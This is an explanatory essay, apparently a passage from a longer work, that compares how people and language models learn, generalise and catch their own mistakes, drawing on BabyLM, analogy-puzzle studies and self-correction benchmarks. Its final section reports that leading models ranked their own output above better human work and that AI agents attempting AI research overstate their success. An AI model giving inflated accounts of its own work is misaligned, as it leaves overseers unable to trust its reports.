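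Progress isn't always rapid in fields where results are easy to check, either. *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked at seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. All are easy to score, but up to August 2026 none showed an acceleration like the one in mathematics or in finding software flaws. The survey suggests several possible reasons, including differences in spending, in how hard each task is for language models and in how much companies keep secret. If success doesn't carry over reliably from one checkable field to another, we can't use success in mathematics to predict how well a model will do in a field where nobody can check the answers.

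## How does human learning compare?

Researchers have measured how well people learn from a few examples, apply what they know in new situations and notice their own mistakes. The results differ so much across these three abilities that an advantage in one is poor evidence of an advantage in another. The case against trusting language models usually compares them with imagined people who do all three well.

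### Two students and a teenage driver

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argued that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thinks people prove that there is a much better way to learn from data, so he doesn't reject the approach itself.

Sutskever began with a puzzle about the models of the time, which did very well on hard tests but blundered in ordinary use. Asked to fix a bug in a program, a model might introduce a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, bring back the first. He suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests, and that the resulting skill doesn't extend far beyond such tasks.

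Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, but to an even greater degree.

The comparison explains how a high score can mislead, but it is weak evidence about people in general. Sutskever says the quick student has the "it" factor and recalls knowing such a student at university. Most students do not become very good at something after 100 hours of practice, so the example compares models with an unusually gifted person.

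His other example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. That is optimistic. The British driving agency's long-standing estimate is 45 hours of lessons and 22 of practice to pass the test. But even 67 hours is very little, and nobody has to score each turn of the wheel. Sutskever's explanation is that people have a good value function, a term from reinforcement learning for an estimate of how well things are going:

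V(s) = expected final score, starting from situation s

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and training then applies that one score to all of them. A value function gives a signal much sooner. If losing a rook cuts a chess player's chance of winning from 60% to 20%, the player can identify the mistake from that drop before the game ends. Likewise, a learner driver can sense that a turn went badly and adjust the next one.

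Sutskever suspects that emotions supply part of this sense. He recalls reading about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence. Machines can also have value functions, which are a standard tool in machine learning. Sutskever says that training can achieve without a value function whatever it can achieve with one, "just more slowly".

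Learning without a teacher is also different from learning without feedback. The driver gets feedback from seeing the car drift towards the kerb. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* describes experiments in which children aged two to four watched a machine that some objects switched on and others didn't. When a new object unexpectedly worked, the children revised their ideas about the cause without instruction. That is impressive, but they could see from the machine that they had been wrong. Premise 4 concerns the harder task of finding an error in your own answer when nothing outside you has shown that there is one.

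### What a child hears

The human advantage is best documented in sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Children can acquire a language from less than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes datasets of about this size as close to what a child hears by age 13. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank says toddlers can produce sentences after taking in about 10 to 30 million words.

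Language models typically train on more than a trillion words. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, released in 2024. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the child's 100 million.

Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* says that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years hears just under 8 million a year, so 92,000 years comes to about 700 billion words. At the same rate, hearing Llama 3.1's training text would take nearly 1.5 million years. However, these figures measure how much text developers used rather than the minimum they needed. Companies with trillions of words available have had little reason to use less.

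In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition first held in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Frank says that training GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator". But *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the winning entries, which used an architecture called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So part of the gap comes from the way developers usually train models, rather than from learning by prediction itself.

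That result needs qualifying, partly because the competition's tests cover only grammar, some language tasks and generalisation, which is much less than people use a chatbot for. The organisers say in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) that models of this size still have difficulty learning a new task from examples in the prompt. More computing also led to better scores in 2024, and one way to use more is to train on the same text repeatedly. The organisers thought hundreds of passes implausible as a model of childhood, so they now generally allow about ten. The standard dataset also doesn't closely match what a child hears. Only 28.4 million of its 100 million words are speech to children, and 15.3 million come from Simple English Wikipedia.

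Children also see what people are talking about, and people answer them. Adding pictures and conversation did not close the gap for language models in the 2025 BabyLM challenge. No entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries, and no entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' own baselines.

Frank and others have since tried training models on recordings of what children see and hear. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used 863 hours of video from cameras worn on young children's heads, along with the recorded speech, to train two kinds of model that connect images with words. The models then had to match words and sentences to pictures, using vocabulary from the training data. Both kinds performed near chance. When trained instead on a similar amount of captioned photographs, they performed nearly as well as CLIP, a model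 trained on far more data from the web.

The difference is how well the words match the pictures. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at a shoe. Lin, Rust and colleagues measured the match by comparing real pairs of words and images with randomly shuffled ones. A score of 0 means no detectable difference between the two. The captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's recordings 0.012.

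This is good evidence that current methods depend on tidy data in a way that children don't. It is weaker evidence about how much better children are, because the models had far less experience than a child: 863 hours is about ten weeks at 12 waking hours a day. The measure of fit also relies on a network trained on web captions, which may miss connections that a child can use, such as the one between a remark and a toy that has just rolled out of sight.

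### A childhood or an evolution?

All these ratios compare a model's pretraining to a person's childhood. But evolution shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network starts with random weights. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human and machine learning there, says that AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart, while people are "intelligent from the start". If he is right, some of what looks like fast learning in people comes from what they are born with.

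Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are good at seeing, hearing and moving. He remembers that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people learn them reliably anyway, he argues, then people "might have just better machine learning, period".

The inference rules out an inborn knowledge of algebra, but not inherited abilities that recent skills depend on. Evolutionary psychologists distinguish abilities that children develop through play and observation from culturally specific ones such as literacy and numeracy, as Bjorklund (2026) explains in *Is Evolutionary Educational Psychology Relevant in the Age of AI?*. A child who starts algebra already has language, a sense of quantity and some idea of what a teacher is pointing at. If people do have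 a better general method of learning, they inherited that too. So the disagreement is over whether evolution supplied specific knowledge or a way of learning.

The size of the human genome gives Sutskever some support. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes. The 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The genome is too small for evolution to have passed on anything like the contents of a pretraining dataset, but it could hold a good learning method, which may take little space to specify, or a few very useful biases. Sutskever also mentions the possibility that human neurons do more computing than researchers assume.

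Pretraining resembles both evolution and schooling, but neither comparison really fits. It starts from almost nothing and produces a system that can then learn quickly, as evolution does, but it also includes textbooks full of algebra, as schooling does, which our ancestors never saw. Sutskever says that pretraining is an attempt to do both jobs and has no real human equivalent.

A fairer test of learning speed might give an educated adult and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar task and count how much practice each needs. The ARC-AGI-3 games are close to such a test. GPT-6 Astra's success at them means that "110,000 times more data" is the wrong figure for predicting how quickly a finished model will learn something new. It doesn't refute Sutskever, whose claim is partly about how much training on similar tasks models need.

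### Scrambled alphabets

Most users care less about how much data a skill required than about whether it still works when conditions change. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis's letter puzzles are the best-known comparison of people and models on this point. The controversy started in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students at several kinds of analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be repeating its training data. They tested it on a reordered alphabet, and it did much worse.

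Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 people. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or used symbols instead. On the simplest puzzles, only the models' scores dropped much, most of all with symbols. Other puzzles added complications, such as a switch from letters to numbers or a reversed sequence. The share of correct answers, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, was:

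| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 20% |

People did better in every row, but they solved the puzzles reliably only in the top one. When the puzzles had a single complication, people got almost two-thirds of them wrong. Some of those answers were reasonable, since a puzzle can have more than one defensible rule and the researchers counted only one as correct.

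Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests measured robustness separately from skill. People and GPT-4 had to find the missing number in a grid. When the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When the gap was elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell to 48%, while people scored 77%.

Children are less skilled but show the same steadiness. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave simple letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and several models, then repeated them with the Greek alphabet and a made-up list of symbols.

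| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

GPT-4o scored higher than the children with the Latin alphabet but lower with symbols. However, the study limited each model's reply to ten tokens, so the models had to answer without writing out any working.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models struggled because they were bad at counting through lists, which a solver has to do to locate "v" in a scrambled alphabet and find the letter two places after it. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it used them to look up positions and did about as well as people, including on a freshly scrambled alphabet.

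Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that "b" is the sixth letter of an altered alphabet to see which letter follows it. They had also checked whether the models could name the next letter in an altered alphabet. GPT-4 always could, so it had the fact it needed for many of the simple puzzles but failed to use it. Difficulty with counting better explains failures on puzzles that skip a letter, since Stevenson and colleagues found that models were worse at naming the letter two places along than the next one.

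Some newer models have scored higher than people on the harder of Webb's scrambled-alphabet puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on 600 puzzles using neighbouring letters and 600 harder ones using letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 got 99% of the first set and 97% of the second right, Kimi-K3 got 91% and 85%, and GLM-5.3 got 59% and 30%. People in Webb's earlier study averaged 51.5% on the harder set.

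GPT-5.4 gets almost everything right on the ordinary alphabet, so on these puzzles the weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found in GPT-4 has gone. A fresh set of puzzles would be more convincing, because these had been public for some time and Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and no symbols. GLM-5.3's result shows that the improvement doesn't extend to every recent model.

### People and unfamiliar problems

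The letter puzzles suit people well, because anyone who can follow a list can solve the simple ones. On other problems, people do much worse when the subject matter changes, even if the logic stays the same.

In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked students whether conclusions followed from what they had just read. One problem went roughly like this: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises leave open that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. Students accepted conclusions at these rates:

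| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

The students accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions more often than good arguments for unbelievable ones. They were using the kind of shortcut that critics attribute to language models, since a true conclusion is often a sign of a good argument but doesn't make the argument good.

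A card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how much people depend on familiar content when they reason. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. To test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", you must turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people get it wrong. *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (Griggs and Cox, 1982) compared an abstract version with one about drinking. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. Nearly three-quarters of the students solved the drinking version, and none solved the abstract one.

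Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to solve the beer problem but fail the letter problem. If a model did the same, critics would reasonably cite it as evidence for premise 3. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave seven models 12 classic reasoning tasks and included easier rewordings of some, to see whether a change in presentation helped models as it helps people.

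People often fail to carry over a solution even when they have just read it. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, used a problem about a doctor whose rays are strong enough to destroy a tumour but would also destroy the healthy tissue in the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people think of it unaided. Others first read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting an army into small groups and sending them along separate roads. Only about 30% then solved the medical problem, but about 75% did once the researchers hinted that the story might help. Most of them could use the analogy but hadn't noticed that there was one. (Holyoak later co-wrote the defence of GPT-3's analogies.)

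So people do not reliably transfer what they know to new problems. Their documented advantage over many models from 2024 is limited to applying a simple, well-understood rule consistently when its symbols change. People often need a hint to recognise a familiar structure in a new subject, and experiments that report no human scores can make a model's failure look less human than it is.

### How often people catch their own mistakes

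Marcus complains that language models don't check their own work, but people often don't either. Asked what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say 10 cents. A few seconds of checking would show that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) reports how more than 3,400 people, mostly university students, answered this and two similar questions. Only 17% got all three right, and a third got none right.

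People catch more of their errors when they work through a longer problem. For *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (1984), Carl Martin Allwood recorded students thinking aloud as they solved statistics problems. The students noticed roughly two-thirds of their own errors, but they were much better at spotting calculation slips than at realising they had chosen the wrong method. This is a problem for anyone relying on their work, because a correct calculation by the wrong method can look right.

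Critics argue that models miss errors because a model's check on its answer comes from the same learned associations as the answer, so it isn't independent. This explanation would apply to people too, since a student checks an answer with the same brain that chose the wrong method. Sutskever's value function, a sense of how well things are going, isn't independent either, because a misunderstanding can affect that sense as well. Yet students catch most of their errors, so a check can be useful without being independent, though how useful has to be measured in both people and models.

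The claim that people are better at this is therefore mostly an assumption. Allwood's figure comes from a small group working on one kind of problem, and neither his study nor Frederick's compared people with a language model. Sutskever's driver example better supports the claim that people are good at a different ability, learning from visible consequences.

Workplaces don't usually rely on people to catch all their own errors. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had students search a spreadsheet for errors he had planted. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. Much of our trust in an accountant's figures or a surgeon's plan depends on someone else having checked them.

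## Can a model find and fix errors in its own answer?

According to Premise 4, a model doesn't notice its own errors because any check it makes relies on the same statistics that produced them. Researchers have tested this by asking models to review their own answers.

To correct its own answer, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it, and a model that can do one of these can't always do the others. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 how much Christina will spend on gift bags if she invites 16 people, the bags cost $2 each, and she needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't turn up. GPT-3.5 took a quarter off the 16 guests, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75 as well, and answered $18. To correct this, a model has to detect that $18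 is wrong, notice that the absent guests were subtracted twice, and subtract them only once, which gives 12 bags and $24.

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to review its answer, it corrected the answer to $24. But it wrongly attributed the error to the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which came from the question.

### When a second look helps

A review can also do harm, because a model may abandon an answer that was right. Suppose a share p of its first answers are right. The review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is:

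p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

Consider two models that each correct 30% of their wrong answers on review (r = 30%) and change 4% of their right answers to wrong ones (b = 4%). The one that starts at 60% accuracy keeps 57.6 points and gains 12, so it ends at 69.6%. The one that starts at 90% keeps 86.4 points and gains 3, so it falls to 89.4%. The stronger model loses accuracy, even though it reviews equally well, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it can change by mistake.

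Review raises accuracy only if (1 − p)r > pb, or equivalently p < r/(r + b), where p is the model's accuracy before review, r is the rate at which it repairs wrong answers, and b is the rate at which it spoils right ones. With these figures, the break-even accuracy is about 88%. The condition is harder to meet when the model is already accurate. A model that is right 99% of the time has to repair wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Several studies measure only r, which isn't enough to determine whether review is worth doing.

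### Reviews guided by the answer key

By 2023 several groups had reported that language models reasoned better after reviewing their own work. Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, repeated the procedure. They prompted a model to answer a question, then to review its answer for problems, and then to answer again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision.

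In the earlier studies, software had compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran the test that way, then took the key away and left the model to decide whether to keep its answer. Researchers call this second arrangement intrinsic self-correction: a model reviews and revises its answer with no outside information about whether it is right. The scores, in per cent, were:

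| | First answer | Reviews with the key | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the answer key is used to send only wrong answers to review, accuracy cannot fall, because no right answer can be changed. The key also reveals which answers are wrong. The common-sense questions have five options each, so guessing at random among the options not yet tried would fix half of the errors, on average, in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it scored with the key.

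Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test halved after a single review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so a prompt to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them. The wording of the prompt probably made things worse by implying that the answer was wrong. In one maths problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that 30 days' worth cost $75, but when then prompted to "find problems with your answer", it reported a mistake in the calculation.

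GPT-4 Turbo lost less accuracy when the wording was more neutral and allowed that the answer might be correct. After two reviews, its accuracy had fallen by about one percentage point on samples of 200 questions, which could be due to chance. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, still fell from 62% to 36.5% on school maths.

Two other results from the study explain gains that people had credited to self-correction. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to maths problems, they answered 83.0% correctly, using nine responses in all. A majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. Voting uses the extra attempts without identifying any errors, so an improvement after extra attempts isn't evidence that a model can find errors.

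The other result came from a writing task that required 20 to 30 given concepts. An earlier study had reported that review raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%, but its first prompt hadn't made clear that the model should use all of them. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt included 81.8%, and review lowered that to 75.1%.

These results come from old models, so the "yet" in the title was a sensible qualification. They did show that asking a model to check its work is not a safeguard by itself, but not why. A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may not have checked for errors at all.

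### Correcting the user but not itself

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply before letting the model continue. The two versions differ only in whether the error is labelled as the user's words or the model's.

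Tsui ran this on 14 openly available models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. They ranged from 7-billion-parameter Qwen models to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which have hundreds of billions. The errors came in three sets: 286 trivial ones, such as naming C as the letter after A; 1,313 school maths solutions with a planted mistake; and 448 harder maths solutions in which a language model really had gone wrong. On average, the models reached the right answer in these percentages of cases:

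| | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | The same, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91 | 50 | 96 |
| School maths | 88 | 18 | 80 |
| Harder maths | 62 | 20 | 50 |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns a blind spot and defines it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that models corrected errors in their own replies only about a third as often as they corrected the same errors in a user's message. This figure is not the share of their own errors that they missed. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

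Some commercial models were also less likely to correct errors in their own replies than errors from the user. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they came from the user, but 42.7% when they appeared in its own reply.

The likely cause is the fine-tuning data. Tsui counted words that signal second thoughts, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in collections of training examples. In ordinary collections, which consist mostly of polished answers, the typical example had none. The typical example had 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. A model trained on polished answers has learned that a confident statement usually comes near the end of a reply, so it stops after making one. When the text continues with "Wait", the model writes a correction because that is the most probable continuation.

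Qwen3-32B can run with or without a reasoning mode, using the same weights. With the mode off, it corrected 4.5% of the errors in its replies, averaged over the three sets. It corrected 79% with "Wait" added and 89% with the reasoning mode on. Reasoning models in general showed little or no blind spot, which suggests that training can teach models to correct their own errors.

Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, differed between the two versions of the same error. Shifting Llama's activity towards the pattern for a user's error raised its correction rate on school maths from 2% to 26%, with no change to the text. A shift of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 2%. "Wait" hardly moved the activity towards the user-error pattern, so it must work in some other way.

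These tests count against premise 4 as stated. The same model caught an error in a user's message but missed the identical error in its own reply, so it had the skill to find the error, but the circumstances of the second case didn't trigger it.

It is less clear how far that applies to ordinary use, because the errors were planted. A model is less likely to be able to recognise a mistake it makes unprompted. Tsui took uncorrected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made on their own and presented them as a user's work. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the test. Tsui reasonably treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch, but they still missed about nine in ten. Premise 4 may describe the outcome quite well for small models' natural mistakes, even if it gets the reason wrong.

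A second gap is that every case in Self-Correction Bench begins with an error, so the test measures how often a model fixes wrong answers (r) but not how often it changes right answers to wrong ones (b). Adding "Wait" to every reply would also prompt the model to reconsider its right answers, and Huang and colleagues found that this kind of reconsideration can lower accuracy.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in models that operate other software. Its benchmark consists of 968 conversations with planted errors, in which an assistant could call on 88 outside tools. The twelve models tested reliably identified the user's mistakes but struggled with the assistant's. They also did much worse when repairing their own earlier tool use than when criticising somebody else's conversation.

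### Finding the faulty step

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and repair separately. Three models, none of them near the frontier, each attempted 500 of the more complex problems from a school maths test. Li then asked each model whether each of its wrong solutions was correct. In separate trials, the models had to check and fix these solutions, first without help and then with a hint about where the error was.

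| | First accuracy | Errors | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. This is possible because a model asked to check a solution can solve the problem again and reach the right answer without identifying the original mistake. GPT-3.5 scored much higher on detection, at 82%, but Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%.

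Li also notes that the strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors, and calls this a paradox. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%), and the margin of uncertainty, 6% to 35%, includes both of the other models' rates.

The pattern, even if real, would not be very paradoxical, since the few problems that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong are presumably the hardest for it. Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, in setting up a problem or in its logic, while weaker ones make arithmetic mistakes. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages are consistent with a sample of only nine. But the idea is plausible, because the students in Allwood's study also found their calculation slips more easily than their wrong methods.

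Li reports that the hints hurt every model, although DeepSeek went from five repairs to eight. They clearly hurt the other two, probably because the hints came from the models themselves. A model that misidentifies the faulty step will then rework a correct step and leave the error in place.

Earlier research had shown that language models can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, therefore tried to make errors easier to locate. In their method, the model writes its reasoning as labelled steps that each do one thing, then picks out the first step that doesn't follow. Software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the last good step.

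The researchers tested eight open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions in maths, science and common sense. When they told a model that its answer was wrong, the method produced gains of 15–31%. It also corrected 34% more wrong solutions than the same procedure did on undivided text. Larger models located their errors more precisely.

Those gains again depend on an answer key to identify wrong answers. When the models had to judge their own answers, the method matched or beat other self-review techniques that regenerate the whole response. So some of the difficulty in locating errors comes from models usually writing their reasoning as one continuous stream, and changing the layout can reduce it, but detecting that an answer is wrong remains the harder problem.

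### Answers that are easy to check

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that could correct an answer wouldn't just give the correct one in the first place. For some problems there is a straightforward reply, which is that checking is much easier than solving. Suppose we have to make A, B and C each true or false so that three conditions hold: A or B is true; A is false or C is true; and B and C are not both true. Finding a solution takes some trial and error, and with many more letters it can take an enormous amount. Checking a proposed solution only means reading down the list. (Here, A and C true and B false will do.)

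Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, included puzzles of this type among six benchmarks. Five models reviewed their own answers with no outside help. The study reports how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which is enough to work out r and b. For the logic puzzles, for the multiple-choice part of a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, and for multiple-choice questions from an expert-level exam, they were, in per cent:

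| | Logic puzzles: r | b | Mixed reasoning: r | b | Expert exam: r | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 | 6 | 12 | 35 | 10 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 0 | 20 | 38 | 12 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | <1 | 11 | 8 | 17 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | <1 | 27 | 23 | 19 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 | 0 | 25 | 3 | 16 | 27 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro for the first two and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.)

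On the logic puzzles, review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 76% to 94% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini Pro corrected the 3% it had got wrong. This is possible because searching for a solution and testing one are different calculations, which Premise 4 does not account for. An error in the search therefore need not recur in the test, even when the same weights carry out both.

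On the mixed reasoning tasks, Gemini Pro's figures nearly match the worked example above, with r at 25% and b at 3.5%. Its score started at 84%, just under its break-even point, and rose by about one percentage point. A model with the same r and b that started at 90% would have scored lower after review. Mistral Large's and Claude Haiku's scores both fell slightly.

The exam shows how a rising score can mislead. On review, Claude Haiku kept only 23% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to lose and replaced 12% of its wrong answers with right ones. This looks more like guessing again than correction. A model that ignored its first answer completely would be right equally often whether that answer had been right or wrong. Claude Haiku was right about twice as often when its first answer had been right, so the review kept only a little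 of what the first attempt had achieved.

The same model had trouble with Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner towards certain words. When asked to reconsider, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The game has no correct clue to check against, and being asked to reconsider seems to have been enough to make the model change its clue. Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each of the mixed reasoning tasks. Review helped more in the tasks rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). It tended to make film recommendations worse or have no effect on them.

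### Reviewing only the doubtful answers

Under this formula, a model could get the benefit of review without most of the harm by reopening only the answers it is unsure about. Suppose it is unsure about 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and r and b remain 30% and 4% among those answers. For the model that starts at 90%, reviewing everything lowers the score by 0.6 points. Reviewing only the unsure answers gains 2.4 points and loses 0.7, for a final score of 91.7%.

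To find its own errors, a model needs lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick which answers to recheck.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested selective review on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The idea had some promise because earlier work they cite showed that language models can estimate whether their own answers are true, but it mostly failed in these tests. The smallest models changed many answers on review, but their confidence was too poor a guide to which changes to accept. The larger models had more informative confidence but hardly ever changed an answer, so there were almost no changes to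 select from. Only one pairing of model and task looked even marginally worthwhile, and its gain on new questions was negligible. The researchers also repeated a published method for confidence-based review, word for word, on Qwen3.5 and didn't get the improvement its inventors had reported.

They also found a problem with the whole literature. Marking software has to pick the final answer out of a model's text, so it marks a reply wrong if the reply runs out of space before stating its answer. If a review then lets the model state the answer it had already worked out, the software counts this as a repair. When a long review runs out of space before restating a right answer, the software counts this as a new error.

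Chen and colleagues found that when the software could not read a meaningful share of answers, changes in readability affected scores more than changes in the answers did. Changing the prompts could turn an apparent harm into an apparent gain. In a smaller test of two much bigger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, review changed accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but the net change was zero among answers the software could read both times.

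Format repair fixes many answers and spoils few. The logic puzzles show the same pattern, so format repair could account for some of the improvement there. It would not obviously explain why, in the mixed reasoning tasks, review helped most where answers were easy to verify. Studies on both sides of the argument need to be checked for format repair, including those that report harm.

### Leading models at work

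Most of these experiments asked small or old models short questions with known answers. Epoch AI instead gives leading models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November results met the employee standard, including the two in the title, from Anthropic and OpenAI.

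In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and ranked their own output above better work by people. The reliance on first attempts could be the problem Tsui describes, where a model has a skill but nothing triggers it, and a prompt or a change in training might fix it. The preference for their own output is more serious, because a model that ranks its own draft above a better one is unlikely to change it, even after repeated reviews.

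Epoch AI also tested whether AI agents could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the earlier paper's improvement. They answer the title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

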